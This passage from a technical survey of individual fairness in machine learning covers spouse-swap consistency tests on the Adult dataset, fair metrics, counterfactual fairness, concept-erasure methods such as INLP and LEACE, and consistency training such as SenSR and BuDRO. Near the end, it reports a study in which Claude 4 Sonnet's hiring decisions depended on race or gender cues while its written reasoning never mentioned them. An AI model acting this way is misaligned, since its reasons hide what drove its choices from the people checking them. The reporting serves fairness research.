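In the Adult tests, a classifier is inconsistent if swapping "husband" for "wife" changes its decision. A defender of projection can object that an attribute may be correlated with gender and still be a legitimate basis for a decision. Men and women work different hours on average, for example, but hours are clearly relevant to predicting income. If a decision changes because of a difference that matters for the task, the change is not unfair.

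### Three cases

People often call an illegitimate stand-in for a protected attribute a proxy, but they disagree about what counts as one. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistics, causes and intentions, and concludes that none is clearly right. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a causal definition by Prince and Schwarcz, under which using an attribute is proxy discrimination if the attribute predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is causally linked to that outcome.

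"Husband" and "wife" fit this definition well. For someone already known to be married, the label adds only their gender, so it helps predict income only as far as gender does. (Whether a classifier may treat married and single people differently is a separate question.)

Working hours are a poor example of a correlated attribute that a fair classifier should ignore. Longer hours tend to raise pay for men and women alike, so they would predict income even if both genders worked the same hours on average.

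A zip code combines many facts about a place, and the task determines which are relevant. In the invented loan data of Vargo and colleagues, the fair metric ignores the racial make-up of an applicant's zip code and compares only credit scores. An insurer pricing flood cover, unlike this lender, would have a reason to use location. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing produces more arrests, so neighbourhood can predict arrests even if people of all races break the law equally often.

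### Are the altered records valid?

Even if a fair classifier should ignore the difference between "husband" and "wife", the test may be a poor way to check whether it does. The test changes a married man's relationship to "wife" but leaves his gender as male. No US state recognised same-sex marriages in 1994, when the census collected these data, so the classifier may have seen no such record in training. Its response to one may be weak evidence of how it treats real people. Vargo and colleagues concede in a footnote that the equivalence of such pairs is "somewhat debatable", and ask whether changing only a person's gender really produces an equivalent person of another gender.

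This objection is weaker against projected classifiers than against the baseline. Projection removes the gender column, so the classifier's input no longer contains the contradiction of a man listed as a wife. His input is identical to that of a woman listed as a wife if their other entries match. If relabelling a married man as a wife changes the classifier's decision, a married woman with his other entries would also receive the changed decision.

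The baseline classifier uses the gender column as an input. A tree that predicted high incomes for all men and low incomes for all women would have perfect spouse consistency, because the test never changes gender. The comparison between projected and ordinary classifiers is therefore less reliable than the projected score itself. A better test would include only married people and change gender and relationship together. It would also avoid labeling people who have never married as husbands and wives, a flaw in the current test that affects both kinds of classifier.

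Testing on altered records does not favour methods that use the fair metric. Vargo and colleagues also wanted to check whether that metric generalises to changes it was not built to ignore, which is a good reason to use a separate test. But the test still assumes that the two copies of a record should get the same decision, and someone has to justify that judgement about who is comparable.

### Expert lists

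The simplest way to decide which attributes a classifier should ignore is to have an expert or a regulator list them. Such a list is easy to publish and dispute, and it works well where people agree, as they might that a sentiment classifier should ignore names.

The attributes a classifier should ignore depend on the task. US lenders must ignore age, for example, but *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the metric for predicting reoffending should take age and sex into account but ignore race. The paper bases this partly on US constitutional law, under which courts examine distinctions by race most strictly and those by age least strictly. It also notes that younger people commit more violence on average.

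For the Adult data, an expert would probably say that a classifier should ignore "husband or wife" but not hours worked. Postcode may need to be ignored only in part, because a lender may need to disregard a neighbourhood's racial make-up but not everything else about it.

### Metrics learned from human judgement

Another approach is to ask people which individuals are comparable and fit a metric to their answers. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, works out how to do this with few difficult questions. She assumes a fair-minded judge who can easily say whether person A is more like B or C, but finds it hard to put a number on the difference. The procedure is:

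1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
2. Use the easy questions to rank everyone else by their distance from r.
3. Ask for numerical distances at a few places in the ranking, and fill in the rest.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

For 1,000 people, the ranking takes roughly 10,000 easy questions, but the numerical step takes far fewer. If two people are at distances 0.3 and 0.5 from r, their estimated distance from each other is 0.2, while the true distance can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Apart from small rounding errors, the estimates are therefore never too large, so a classifier that is fair under the estimates is also fair under the true metric. But the estimates can be much too small. Two people who are both 0.3 from r get an estimated distance of zero, even if they differ in ways that matter. Ilvento reduces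 this problem by combining several reference points.

Ilvento's main results assume that the judges agree, but real people often do not. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 self-reported former jurors to rate 200 defendants' risk of reoffending and decide whether to grant bail. On average, participants granted bail to 19% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 76.5%.

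Wang and colleagues then fitted metrics to the risk ratings, not to judgments about who deserves similar treatment. If a respondent believes that people from a certain neighbourhood are dangerous, that belief affects the ratings and therefore the metric.

Mukherjee and colleagues' method can learn a metric from pairs that people have labelled comparable or not, but for the Adult dataset they derived the labels from gender and income class. They labelled two people comparable if their genders differed and their income class was the same, and not comparable if their income classes differed. If an employer underpaid a woman, this rule could make her comparable to less qualified men in the same income class. The classifier trained with the resulting metric had a spouse consistency of up to 0.966, but the experiment does not show whom people would consider comparable.

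Nguyen and colleagues showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants with similar criminal records, one rated low risk and the other high risk, and asked whether the difference in ratings was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal records, and others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

| Shown with the criminal record | Share of answers that called the difference fair |
|---|---|
| nothing | 54% |
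| race | 56% |
| sex | 54% |
| age | 58% |

None of the differences between these groups was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason to treat race differently from sex. The conclusion that a metric should ignore only race rests on the legal and policy arguments. Participants' views were clearer on which attributes a risk model should use, with 35.5% supporting the use of age, 17.5% sex and 6% race. In more than half of the answers, participants accepted opposite ratings for people with similar records, even when no demographic information was shown. Either these participants did not find the records similar enough, or they do not accept the principle of individual fairness in this setting.

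Newer proposals improve how researchers collect and use such judgements. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from the same kind of easy question that Ilvento uses, but allow for random errors in the answers. They prove that their algorithm quickly converges to the true metric, if there is one. When people disagree, researchers cannot determine whose metric to use by collecting more data.

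*Elicited Adaptation* (2026) separates the question of whether a risk tool should treat two defendants similarly from the question of how far apart their scores may be. Earlier studies often merged the two. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of Caucasian defendants, and the researchers fitted a separate metric for each group. The profiles did not state race, though the task heading named the group. Because each metric covers only one group, neither can be used to determine which African-American and Caucasian defendants are comparable.

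None of these studies asked people about husbands and wives, working hours or postcodes. Most people would probably judge a husband and a wife with otherwise equal records to be similar, and people with very different working hours to be less similar. Their answers about postcode would probably depend on the task and what they knew about the area.

Yeom and Fredrikson suggest starting from the classifier instead, because it may be easier to judge a metric than to invent one. They find the smallest metric of a given type under which the classifier is fair, then ask whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear model, this metric multiplies the difference in each feature by the absolute value of the feature's weight and adds up the results.

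For the projected classifier in the three-feature example, swapping husband for wife is as large a change under this metric as half a standard deviation of weekly work hours. If a standard deviation is 12 hours, anyone who calls this classifier fair must accept that being a wife instead of a husband matters as much as working six hours more or less a week.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues use a causal model to decide whom to compare. A classifier is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In this comparison, the features that the protected attribute affects change with it, and everything else about the person stays the same.

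Suppose that, in a simple causal model, weekly hours equal 36, plus 6 for a man, plus a personal component that does not depend on gender. For a husband who works 46 hours, the comparison has three steps:

1. Infer his personal component: 46 − 36 − 6 = 4.
2. Change his gender to female, which also changes "husband" to "wife".
3. Recalculate the hours: 36 + 4 = 40.

A counterfactually fair classifier must treat this husband the same as a wife who works 40 hours, whereas the altered-record test compares him with a wife who works 46.

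The projected classifier in the three-feature example passes this counterfactual test because its score does not change along (1, −1, 0.5), which is exactly the difference between a husband and a wife who works six hours less. At equal hours, it raises the wife's score by 4/3, so it fails the altered-record test. Depending on the account of fairness, the same behaviour is either a fair correction for the effect of gender on hours or unfair treatment of the husband.

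But this agreement with counterfactual fairness is a coincidence. The 0.5 in the protected direction measures how much hours help predict gender when the other features are known, not how gender affects hours. If being a man added only three hours, the right comparison would be with a wife who works 43 hours, and her score would be 2/3 higher than the husband's.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that the protected attribute does not cause. In the example, it could use the personal component of 4 but generally not the full 46 hours. If race affects where people live, it would treat neighbourhood the same way. Isolating this information sometimes requires knowing the protected attribute. In another of their examples, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer who knows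 both race and car colour can correct for this difference, but using colour without race may lead the insurer to overcharge that group.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, apply this reasoning to a woman whose loan application is rejected. She has a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Their causal model predicts that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, so they compare the bank's decision with its decisions about men who have roughly those figures. This method found more cases of possible discrimination than comparing women with men on similar salaries did. The bank could reply that she must repay the loan from her actual salary, so the dispute is about whether a lender should correct for unequal pay that it did not cause.

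Causal accounts can make exceptions for attributes such as hours. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes "resolving" variables, which the protected attribute influences but which the modeller does not consider discriminatory. If the modeller declares hours resolving, the classifier may use all 46 hours. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), a proxy is likewise a variable that the protected attribute affects and that someone has chosen to label a proxy. The causal model shows how gender affects hours, but people still have to decide whether that effect may influence the classifier's decision.

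Some critics object to the approach itself. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) argues that a decision can be fair without being counterfactually fair. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) questions whether it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race, since race may be a social category and not a separable biological trait. Alvarez and Ruggieri respond that a correct causal model allows for race's effects on a person's other attributes. This answers the complaint that counterfactuals change race and hold everything else fixed, but it doesn't settle whether the imagined person makes sense. They also acknowledge that no causal model is known to be the true one, and treat such a model as an agreed view of the problem.

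### What depends on the choice of metric

The three approaches give different answers for the three attributes:

| Attribute | Expert list | Human judgement | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband or wife | probably ignore | probably ignore, but untested | change with gender, along with other affected features |
| Working hours | probably use | probably use, but untested | use only the part gender does not cause, unless declared resolving |
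| Postcode | depends on the task | depends on the task and the judges | use only the part race does not cause, unless an exception applies |

Blindness alone does not guarantee fairness under any of these definitions. Even if the projected metric is exactly right, a blind classifier may not be smooth. Blindness guarantees counterfactual fairness, which does not use a distance, only if every change the causal model produces lies in the protected subspace.

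The size of the failure on Adult depends on the metric. If the husband and wife copies are at distance zero, every changed decision in the spouse test is a violation. The projected metric puts them a small distance apart, so a predicted probability that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 may be acceptable even though it changes the class. Under counterfactual fairness, the test does not measure violations, because it leaves unchanged hours and other features that gender may affect.

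## Whether removing more information solves the problem

A defender of projection could argue that it failed these tests only because the engineers removed too little. On the Adult data they deleted three directions from a 41-dimensional space, and the classifier could still learn about gender from the rest. If they had deleted everything that predicts gender, "husband" and "wife" might have stopped affecting the decision.

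### Why a gender model's weights are the wrong direction

The main protected direction on the Adult dataset was the weight vector of a model that predicts gender. A small example shows how well a new model may still predict gender after that direction is removed.

Suppose we measure two features of the people in two groups. Within each group, both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, so the covariance matrix is [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The first feature averages one unit higher in the first group and the second has the same average in both, so the difference between the groups' averages is (1, 0).

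The second feature still helps a linear classifier tell the groups apart. Someone with a high value on it probably has a high value on the first feature too, for reasons unrelated to group, so the classifier subtracts part of the second value from the first. The best weights are the inverse covariance matrix times the difference in averages, which is (4/3, −2/3), or the direction (2, −1).

| Deleted direction | Most revealing direction left | Difference in averages along it | Standard deviation along it | Difference in standard deviations | Best accuracy at guessing the group |
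|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, −1) | 0.89 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 72% |
| (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 1.18 | 0.38 | 57% |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The last column assumes groups of equal size and normally distributed features. Deleting the classifier's direction leaves a third of the separation between the groups, while deleting the direction between the group averages leaves none. So the defender is right that the projection tested on Adult may not have removed even the linear information about gender.

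### Repeating the projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with the leftover information by repeating the procedure. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute.
2. Project out its weights.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected data, and continue until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the largest group.

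In the two-feature example, INLP's second round deletes (1, 2) and leaves nothing, so it removes the second feature even though that feature's average was the same in both groups. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared INLP on word vectors with a single projection along the difference in averages. The single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbours less, although INLP did better on a test of word associations.

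Ravfogel and colleagues also show how much gender information the earlier methods had left in the word vectors. They labelled words as male or female by their component along the direction from "she" to "he", and a linear classifier could predict these labels perfectly from the original vectors. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man", its accuracy was still 80.7%. Removing ten directions learned by INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds of INLP reduced it to 49.3%, no better than chance. But a small neural network could recover the labels with 85.0% accuracy, so most of the information had survived in nonlinear form, as Gonen and Goldberg had found with hard debiasing.

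### Removing all linear information at once

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier cannot predict the protected attribute better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average on every feature. This condition is equivalent to every feature having zero covariance with the protected attribute.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for the usual convex loss functions, replacing each person with their group's average never increases a linear classifier's expected loss. If the group averages are identical, this replacement turns everyone into the same point, so no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than the best one that gives everyone the same answer.

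For two groups, the method therefore has to delete only one direction, the difference in averages, which leaves open where the points land. In the two-feature example, with both features measured from their overall averages, the method can move a person at (x₁, x₂) to any point whose first coordinate depends only on x₂.

Orthogonal projection moves the person to (0, x₂). Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) moves them to (x₂/2, x₂), replacing the first feature with its best linear prediction from the second. With groups of equal size, the average squared change is 1.25 for orthogonal projection and 1 for LEACE. Orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point on a fixed line, while LEACE also chooses the line to minimize the average squared change. Here that line is not perpendicular to the deleted direction, so the projection is called oblique.

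A classifier can meet the zero-covariance condition and still respond to the change from husband to wife. Using the same three features (husband, wife and working hours), suppose now that 60% of men are husbands, 20% of women are wives, and men's hours average 0.4 standard deviations longer than women's. Men's averages minus women's are then (0.6, −0.2, 0.4). Projecting out this direction changes the husband-to-wife swap from (−1, 1, 0) to (−1/7, 5/7, 4/7). The swap keeps about two-thirds of its length, which falls from 1.41 to 0.93, even though no linear classifier can now predict gender better than a constant guess.

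The condition concerns the average man and the average woman, whereas the consistency test changes one person's record. On these data, a linear classifier could still give a person the same score after the swap. But if it also used hours, it would have to lower every spouse's score by as much as an extra standard deviation of hours raises it, because the deletion makes the average scores of men and women equal.

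Zhao and Ng's experiment on the Adult dataset is the closest real example. Their projection gave both groups the same average on every coordinate, so by the theorem it removed all linear information about group membership from the data used to calculate those averages. Comparable people still received different probabilities, and a penalty could reduce those differences.

### Biographies before and after refitting

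Both methods have also been tested on the online biographies that Prost and colleagues used, where a classifier predicts a person's occupation. BERT, an early language model, turned each biography into a vector. For INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues also tried simple word counts. The last column shows the root-mean-square group gap between men and women across 28 occupations.

| Method | Accuracy before and after | Group gap before and after |
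|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE, BERT, before refitting | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, after refitting | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

The last two rows show the effect of retraining. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, it gained 0.8 percentage points of accuracy and lost about two-thirds of the improvement in the group gap. The edited vectors had the same average for all men as for all women, but not necessarily for male and female nurses. A refitted classifier can use any remaining difference within an occupation.

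Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem, so in each round of INLP they trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, to reduce gender information within occupations as well. They still warn that the method is not designed to ensure any standard measure of fairness and does not prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute.

In a more controlled test, a classifier predicted whether a tweet was happy or sad, using data that varied in how strongly the writer's dialect, African-American or standard American English, was linked to the answer. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, INLP lowered accuracy by one percentage point and reduced the group gap from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, INLP reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. Removing more information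 reduced accuracy most where the protected attribute was most useful for the task.

### Trying to keep what predicts the label

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method intended to avoid this loss. SPLICE deletes the same direction as LEACE but leaves each feature's covariance with the label unchanged.

Suppose both features in the two-feature example have the same covariance with the label. SPLICE then moves (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), which preserves that covariance. Orthogonal projection gave (0, x₂) and LEACE gave (x₂/2, x₂). All three results depend only on x₂.

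A linear classifier can make the same predictions after retraining on the output of any projection that deletes the same directions. Holstege and colleagues prove that it does so whenever training has a unique best solution and does not penalise large weights. Under those conditions, switching between these projections cannot improve accuracy or fairness.

The choice between SPLICE and LEACE does matter when training penalises large weights or when the classifier stays fixed. In one test, Holstege and colleagues varied how strongly gender in the training data predicted whether a biography described a professor, then tested the classifier on data where the two were unrelated. The stronger the link in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and for the combination of gender and occupation with the lowest accuracy.

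They also edited the last layer of Meta's Llama language models and measured the odds that the model would continue a sentence about, for example, a plumber with "he" instead of "she". Each occupation had a stereotype score for how stereotypically male it is and a factual score for how male it is by definition, which is low for "waitress". In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one extra point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. One extra point on the factual score multiplied the odds by 15.71 before editing, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLICE. SPLICE removed the effect of the stereotype and kept the factual information, but it made the model rely on that information more than before. Holstege and colleagues add that SPLICE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

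Shi and colleagues, who add back the directions shared by the label and the protected attribute one at a time, train a classifier at each step. Among those that keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on validation data, they choose the one with the smallest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, they report these averages:

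| Method | Accuracy | Difference in positive predictions | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nothing removed | 84.9% | 17.4 points | 6.9 points |
| INLP | 68.3% | 4.2 points | 4.8 points |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 76.9% | 3.8 points | 4.4 points |

A classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 75% of the time and have no gap between groups on either measure, so it would score better than INLP in every column. Shi and colleagues' method is only slightly more accurate than that, and it kept 91% of the original accuracy on the test data, short of the 95% target. It did much better on the bank customers, where accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.7% while the difference between groups in positive predictions fell from 6.7 points to 0.5.

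### Equal averages can require unequal treatment

If a protected attribute is associated with the outcome, removing all linear information about it forces any useful linear score to treat the groups differently. In Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. A score that averages 1 among high earners and 0 among low earners, for both men and women, would therefore average 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women. Removing all linear information about sex rules out such a score, because every linear score must then have the same average for both groups.

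After LEACE, every linear score must have the same average for men and women, so this score is no longer possible. A linear score that still separates high earners from low earners by one unit must average 0.20 higher for women than for men in the same income class, unless it separates the classes more sharply for one gender than for the other.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the attribute is associated with the label, any edited data that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both in the whole population and among people with the same label also loses all linear information about the label. SPLICE keeps that information by design, so it cannot hide the attribute in both cases.

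He and colleagues demonstrate the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that a patient has been treated. Most patients with a tube also had a collapsed lung. The table shows how often a linear classifier ranked an X-ray with a collapsed lung above one with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

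| Image vectors | Collapsed lung, no tube | Collapsed lung, tube |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 95% |
| After LEACE | 81% | 61% |
| After removal within each diagnosis | 85% | 89% |

The classifier was initially slightly better at recognising a collapsed lung in treated patients than in untreated ones, probably because it used the tube as a clue. After LEACE, it was much worse at recognising the condition in treated patients than in untreated ones, so the gap between people with the same diagnosis had reversed and grown.

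The last row comes from a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis. It resembles Bower and colleagues' adjustment, which compared defendants with the same later outcome. The variant restored most of the lost accuracy, but more flexible classifiers could still detect the tube. Their score for distinguishing patients with and without a tube within the same diagnosis was 0.87 originally and 0.77 after either LEACE or the variant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

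He and colleagues were studying privacy, and the tube is not a protected attribute in the usual sense, but the same arithmetic applies to gender and income. Whether the forced difference is unfair depends on the fair metric, since two people in the same income class may differ in other ways that matter.

### Complete independence is still not individual fairness

One possible response is to remove all information about the protected attribute, nonlinear as well as linear, and some methods aim for this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, train a neural network to make the vectors of people in the same group as unlike each other as possible, so that they share no pattern that reveals the group. A nonlinear classifier recovered significantly less about the protected attribute from these vectors than from those produced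 by earlier methods.

A low recovery rate does not prove independence, because a more powerful classifier might recover more. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves that limiting the mutual information between the edited data and the protected attribute also limits the difference in positive decisions between groups, whatever classifier someone later trains. If the mutual information is zero, the difference is zero too. The paper warns that full independence may greatly reduce accuracy. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible to block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

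Even perfect removal would give a guarantee only about groups. Suppose a college uses a test on which two groups' scores are normally distributed, with averages of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The college replaces each applicant's score with their percentile within their own group. Percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, so no classifier could use them to tell the groups apart.

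A score of 60 becomes the 50th percentile in the first group and the 84th in the second. If the college admits everyone above the 70th percentile, it rejects an applicant from the first group with a score of 65 and admits one from the second with a score of 56. Two applicants with a score of 60, one from each group, also get different decisions. If the score captures everything relevant, the fair distance between these two is zero, so the college violates individual fairness for every value of L.

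As with regression adjustment, changing only the group recorded for an applicant could also change the decision.

The college could make its decisions independent of group, but only with a strange rule, such as admitting everyone with a score between 45 and 65. That rule would admit 62% of each group but reject everyone with the best scores. Any rule that admits applicants above a single cut-off admits more of the first group than of the second.

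The best reply is that percentiles within each group are the right measure if the test is biased. Suppose the test understates the ability of everyone in the second group by 10 points. A score of 60 in that group then represents the same ability as a 70 in the first, and both are at the 84th percentile of their groups. Ranking within groups would treat people of equal ability equally, unlike using the raw scores. McNamara and colleagues similarly say that when records of past decisions are biased, statistical parity may be a better standard than one that relies on those records.

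This defence works only if bias accounts for the whole difference between the groups. If the test understates the second group's scores by only 4 points, a 60 in that group represents the same ability as a 64 in the first group, which is at the first group's 66th percentile. Ranking within groups would still put the 60 at the 84th percentile. The college needs evidence about the test to decide how much of the difference to remove, and it cannot get that evidence by checking that the edited scores are independent of group.

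McNamara and colleagues also prove a guarantee that weakens as the editing changes the data more, which suggests removing less. Suppose a decision rule is individually fair on the original data, and the editing moves at most a fraction δ of people by more than a distance ε. The same decisions, carried over to the edited data, then violate the fairness inequality for at most a fraction 2δ of random pairs, if we allow every pair an extra distance of 2ε. For example, if the editing moves 5% of people by more than 0.1, at most 10% of pairs violate the inequality with an allowance of 0.2.

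### Race and gender directions inside language models

The most favourable evidence for removal comes from Karvonen and Marks, whose edit reduced racial and gender differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points. The edit usually did little damage. Three of the four models lost 0.1 to 1.1 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and the smallest lost 3.7. In settings where the models had shown no bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edited models did not achieve equality by rejecting everyone, as Nguyen and Tan's model sometimes did.

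In most of these tests, Karvonen and Marks signalled race or gender through the candidate's name. The alumni network test changed one correlated attribute, the candidate's college. They tried to choose comparable colleges: Howard and Georgetown in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory in Atlanta.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or academic focus, but the success of the edit suggests that the models were responding to race. The edit worked on more than names, which is better evidence than a test that changes only what the engineer has already deleted.

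But it covers only one kind of correlated attribute. A résumé can also suggest gender through a career break, part-time work or a women's sports team, and several weak clues may combine into a strong one. Karvonen and Marks did not alter these clues. Their main results are also differences in interview rates, which can hide reversed decisions for individual applicants.

They did look at such reversals in one unedited model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. In a scenario where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points, its decision on 63 résumés depended on the demographic signal, but its written reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. An employer who checked only the stated reasons would have missed the problem, so counting reversals in the same way would be a useful test of an edited model.

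The 2026 studies of removal did not run that test. He and colleagues measured how well classifiers could recover attributes and diagnoses from image vectors, Kresin and colleagues measured word associations, and Shao and colleagues compared groups of writers. A closer equivalent of the husband-and-wife test would change one correlated detail at a time in each résumé, such as a career break, and count how many decisions changed.

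## Training a classifier to be consistent instead

To guarantee individual fairness, projection also needs the classifier to be smooth, and deleting more directions does not make it smoother. Consistency training targets smoothness directly. It leaves the records unchanged and uses the protected subspace only to measure how comparable two records are. It then trains the classifier to do well on every record comparable to one in the training data.

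The idea comes from hiring studies in which researchers send employers the same résumés under different names. *SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) describes a US example in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names. Such a study tests one change, chosen in advance. But an auditor of a computer model can search for the most harmful comparable change, and an engineer can then train the model on what the search finds.

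### Sensitive subspace robustness

Yurochkin and colleagues call their version sensitive subspace robustness, or SenSR. Suppose the training data contain n people with records xᵢ and true classes yᵢ. A search moves each record to a new point xᵢ′, keeping the class label the same, and training looks for the classifier h that does best against the worst such moves:

minimise over h the maximum over x₁′, …, xₙ′ of (1/n) Σ loss(h(xᵢ′), yᵢ),

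subject to (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ, xᵢ′)² ≤ ε.

Here d is the fair metric, the distance between projected records, so moving a record within the protected subspace adds no distance. Any other move counts against the limit ε, which Yurochkin and colleagues call a "moving budget". They call a classifier distributionally robustly fair if its worst-case loss stays below a chosen limit.

It would be awkward to divide one budget among thousands of records, so the algorithm replaces it with a price λ per unit of squared fair distance:

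1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, search for the point x′ with the highest value of loss(h(x′), yᵢ) − λ d(xᵢ, x′)².
3. If the average squared distance travelled exceeds ε, raise λ. If it is below ε, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss at the points found.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

On Adult, the search in step 2 took 50 steps inside the protected subspace, where movement adds no fair distance, and then 40 steps in any direction. The budget for squared fair distance was 0.001, so a typical move outside the subspace covered a fair distance of about 0.03. If a standard deviation of weekly hours is 12, that is equivalent to a little over 20 minutes of work a week.

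### One swap from husband to wife

In the earlier three-feature example, a logistic regression trained on projected records gave a husband a 40% probability of a high income, and 72% when "husband" was changed to "wife" in his record. If he actually has a low income, the loss is 0.51 for the husband version and 1.26 for the wife version. The fair distance between the two versions is 0.471, and its square is 0.22.

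At λ = 1, the penalty for moving to the wife version is 0.22, which leaves 1.04, well above the 0.51 from staying put. At λ = 5, the penalty for the full swap rises to 1.11, which leaves less than staying put. A shorter move still leaves more than staying put, and the search would stop about 30% of the way from husband to wife.

SenSR then trains the classifier to predict a low income at the point the search found. For a high-earning wife, the search moves the other way, towards "husband", and SenSR trains the classifier to predict a high income there. Both updates shrink the effect of the swap. Training on projected records alone includes neither update, because it uses only each person's own record.

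The search follows the swap only because this particular model happens to be steepest in that direction.

### Why the search makes a classifier smoother

When the budget is small, the extra loss from a move is roughly the slope of the loss multiplied by the distance. The most damaging way to share the budget among all the records then raises the average loss by about

√ε × (root-mean-square slope).

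With ε = 0.001, a root-mean-square slope of 5 adds about 0.16 to the loss, and a slope of 1 adds about 0.03. Training therefore penalizes steepness even at small positive distances, whereas ordinary training on projected data does not. The search has no distance limit inside the protected subspace, so any slope there incurs a large penalty.

However, SenSR has the same geometric problem as projection. If a classifier completely ignores the protected direction w, the swap still has the same effect as extra working hours, so SenSR can reduce that effect only by making the classifier respond less to hours as well. This probably partly explains why SenSR improved spouse consistency on Adult but lost accuracy.

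### Decision trees

SenSR searches by following the slope of the loss, which doesn't work for decision trees. A tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them, so the slope can't be used to choose a direction. Vargo and colleagues solved this with BuDRO, which searches only among records already in the training data. BuDRO is the method used for the trees "trained for consistency" in the earlier tables.

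For each person, BuDRO searches the other people's records for the one that gives the highest loss with this person's label, minus a penalty for the squared fair distance between the two records. It puts extra weight on that record, paired with this person's label, and trains the next tree on the weighted data. For example, it may pair a low-earning husband's label with the record of a comparable wife, so that the tree is trained to predict a low income for her record, whatever she earns.

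Solving the problem directly requires a variable for every pair of people, about 1.3 billion for the Adult training set. Vargo and colleagues reduce it to finding the value of a single dual variable and then checking the pairs. To save more time, they suggest checking only each person's near neighbours.

The restriction makes the search weaker. If a tree treats two comparable kinds of people differently but the training data contain only one of them, BuDRO can't find the problem. For example, if the data include a husband with an unusual job but no comparable wife, BuDRO can't check whether the tree would treat such a wife differently.

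More data reduces the error, but slowly when there are many features. Vargo and colleagues prove an error bound in which the part due to the restricted search shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where d is the number of dimensions the search has to cover. Halving that part takes 16 times as much data if d = 2, and about a million times as much if d = 10. They expect the relevant d to be smaller than the number of features, because the metric keeps the search close to the few directions in which protected attributes vary.

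### Penalising different outputs

SenSR trains a classifier to have low loss on comparable records, which isn't quite the same as giving them similar outputs. Suppose the model gives a low-earning wife a 72% probability of a high income. Changing her record to "husband" lowers the probability to 40%, which is closer to the truth. SenSR searches for changes that raise the loss, so it passes over this one, even though the two versions get very different outputs.

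Yurochkin and Sun fix this with sensitive set invariance, or SenSeI, which minimises

(ordinary loss) + ρ × R(h).

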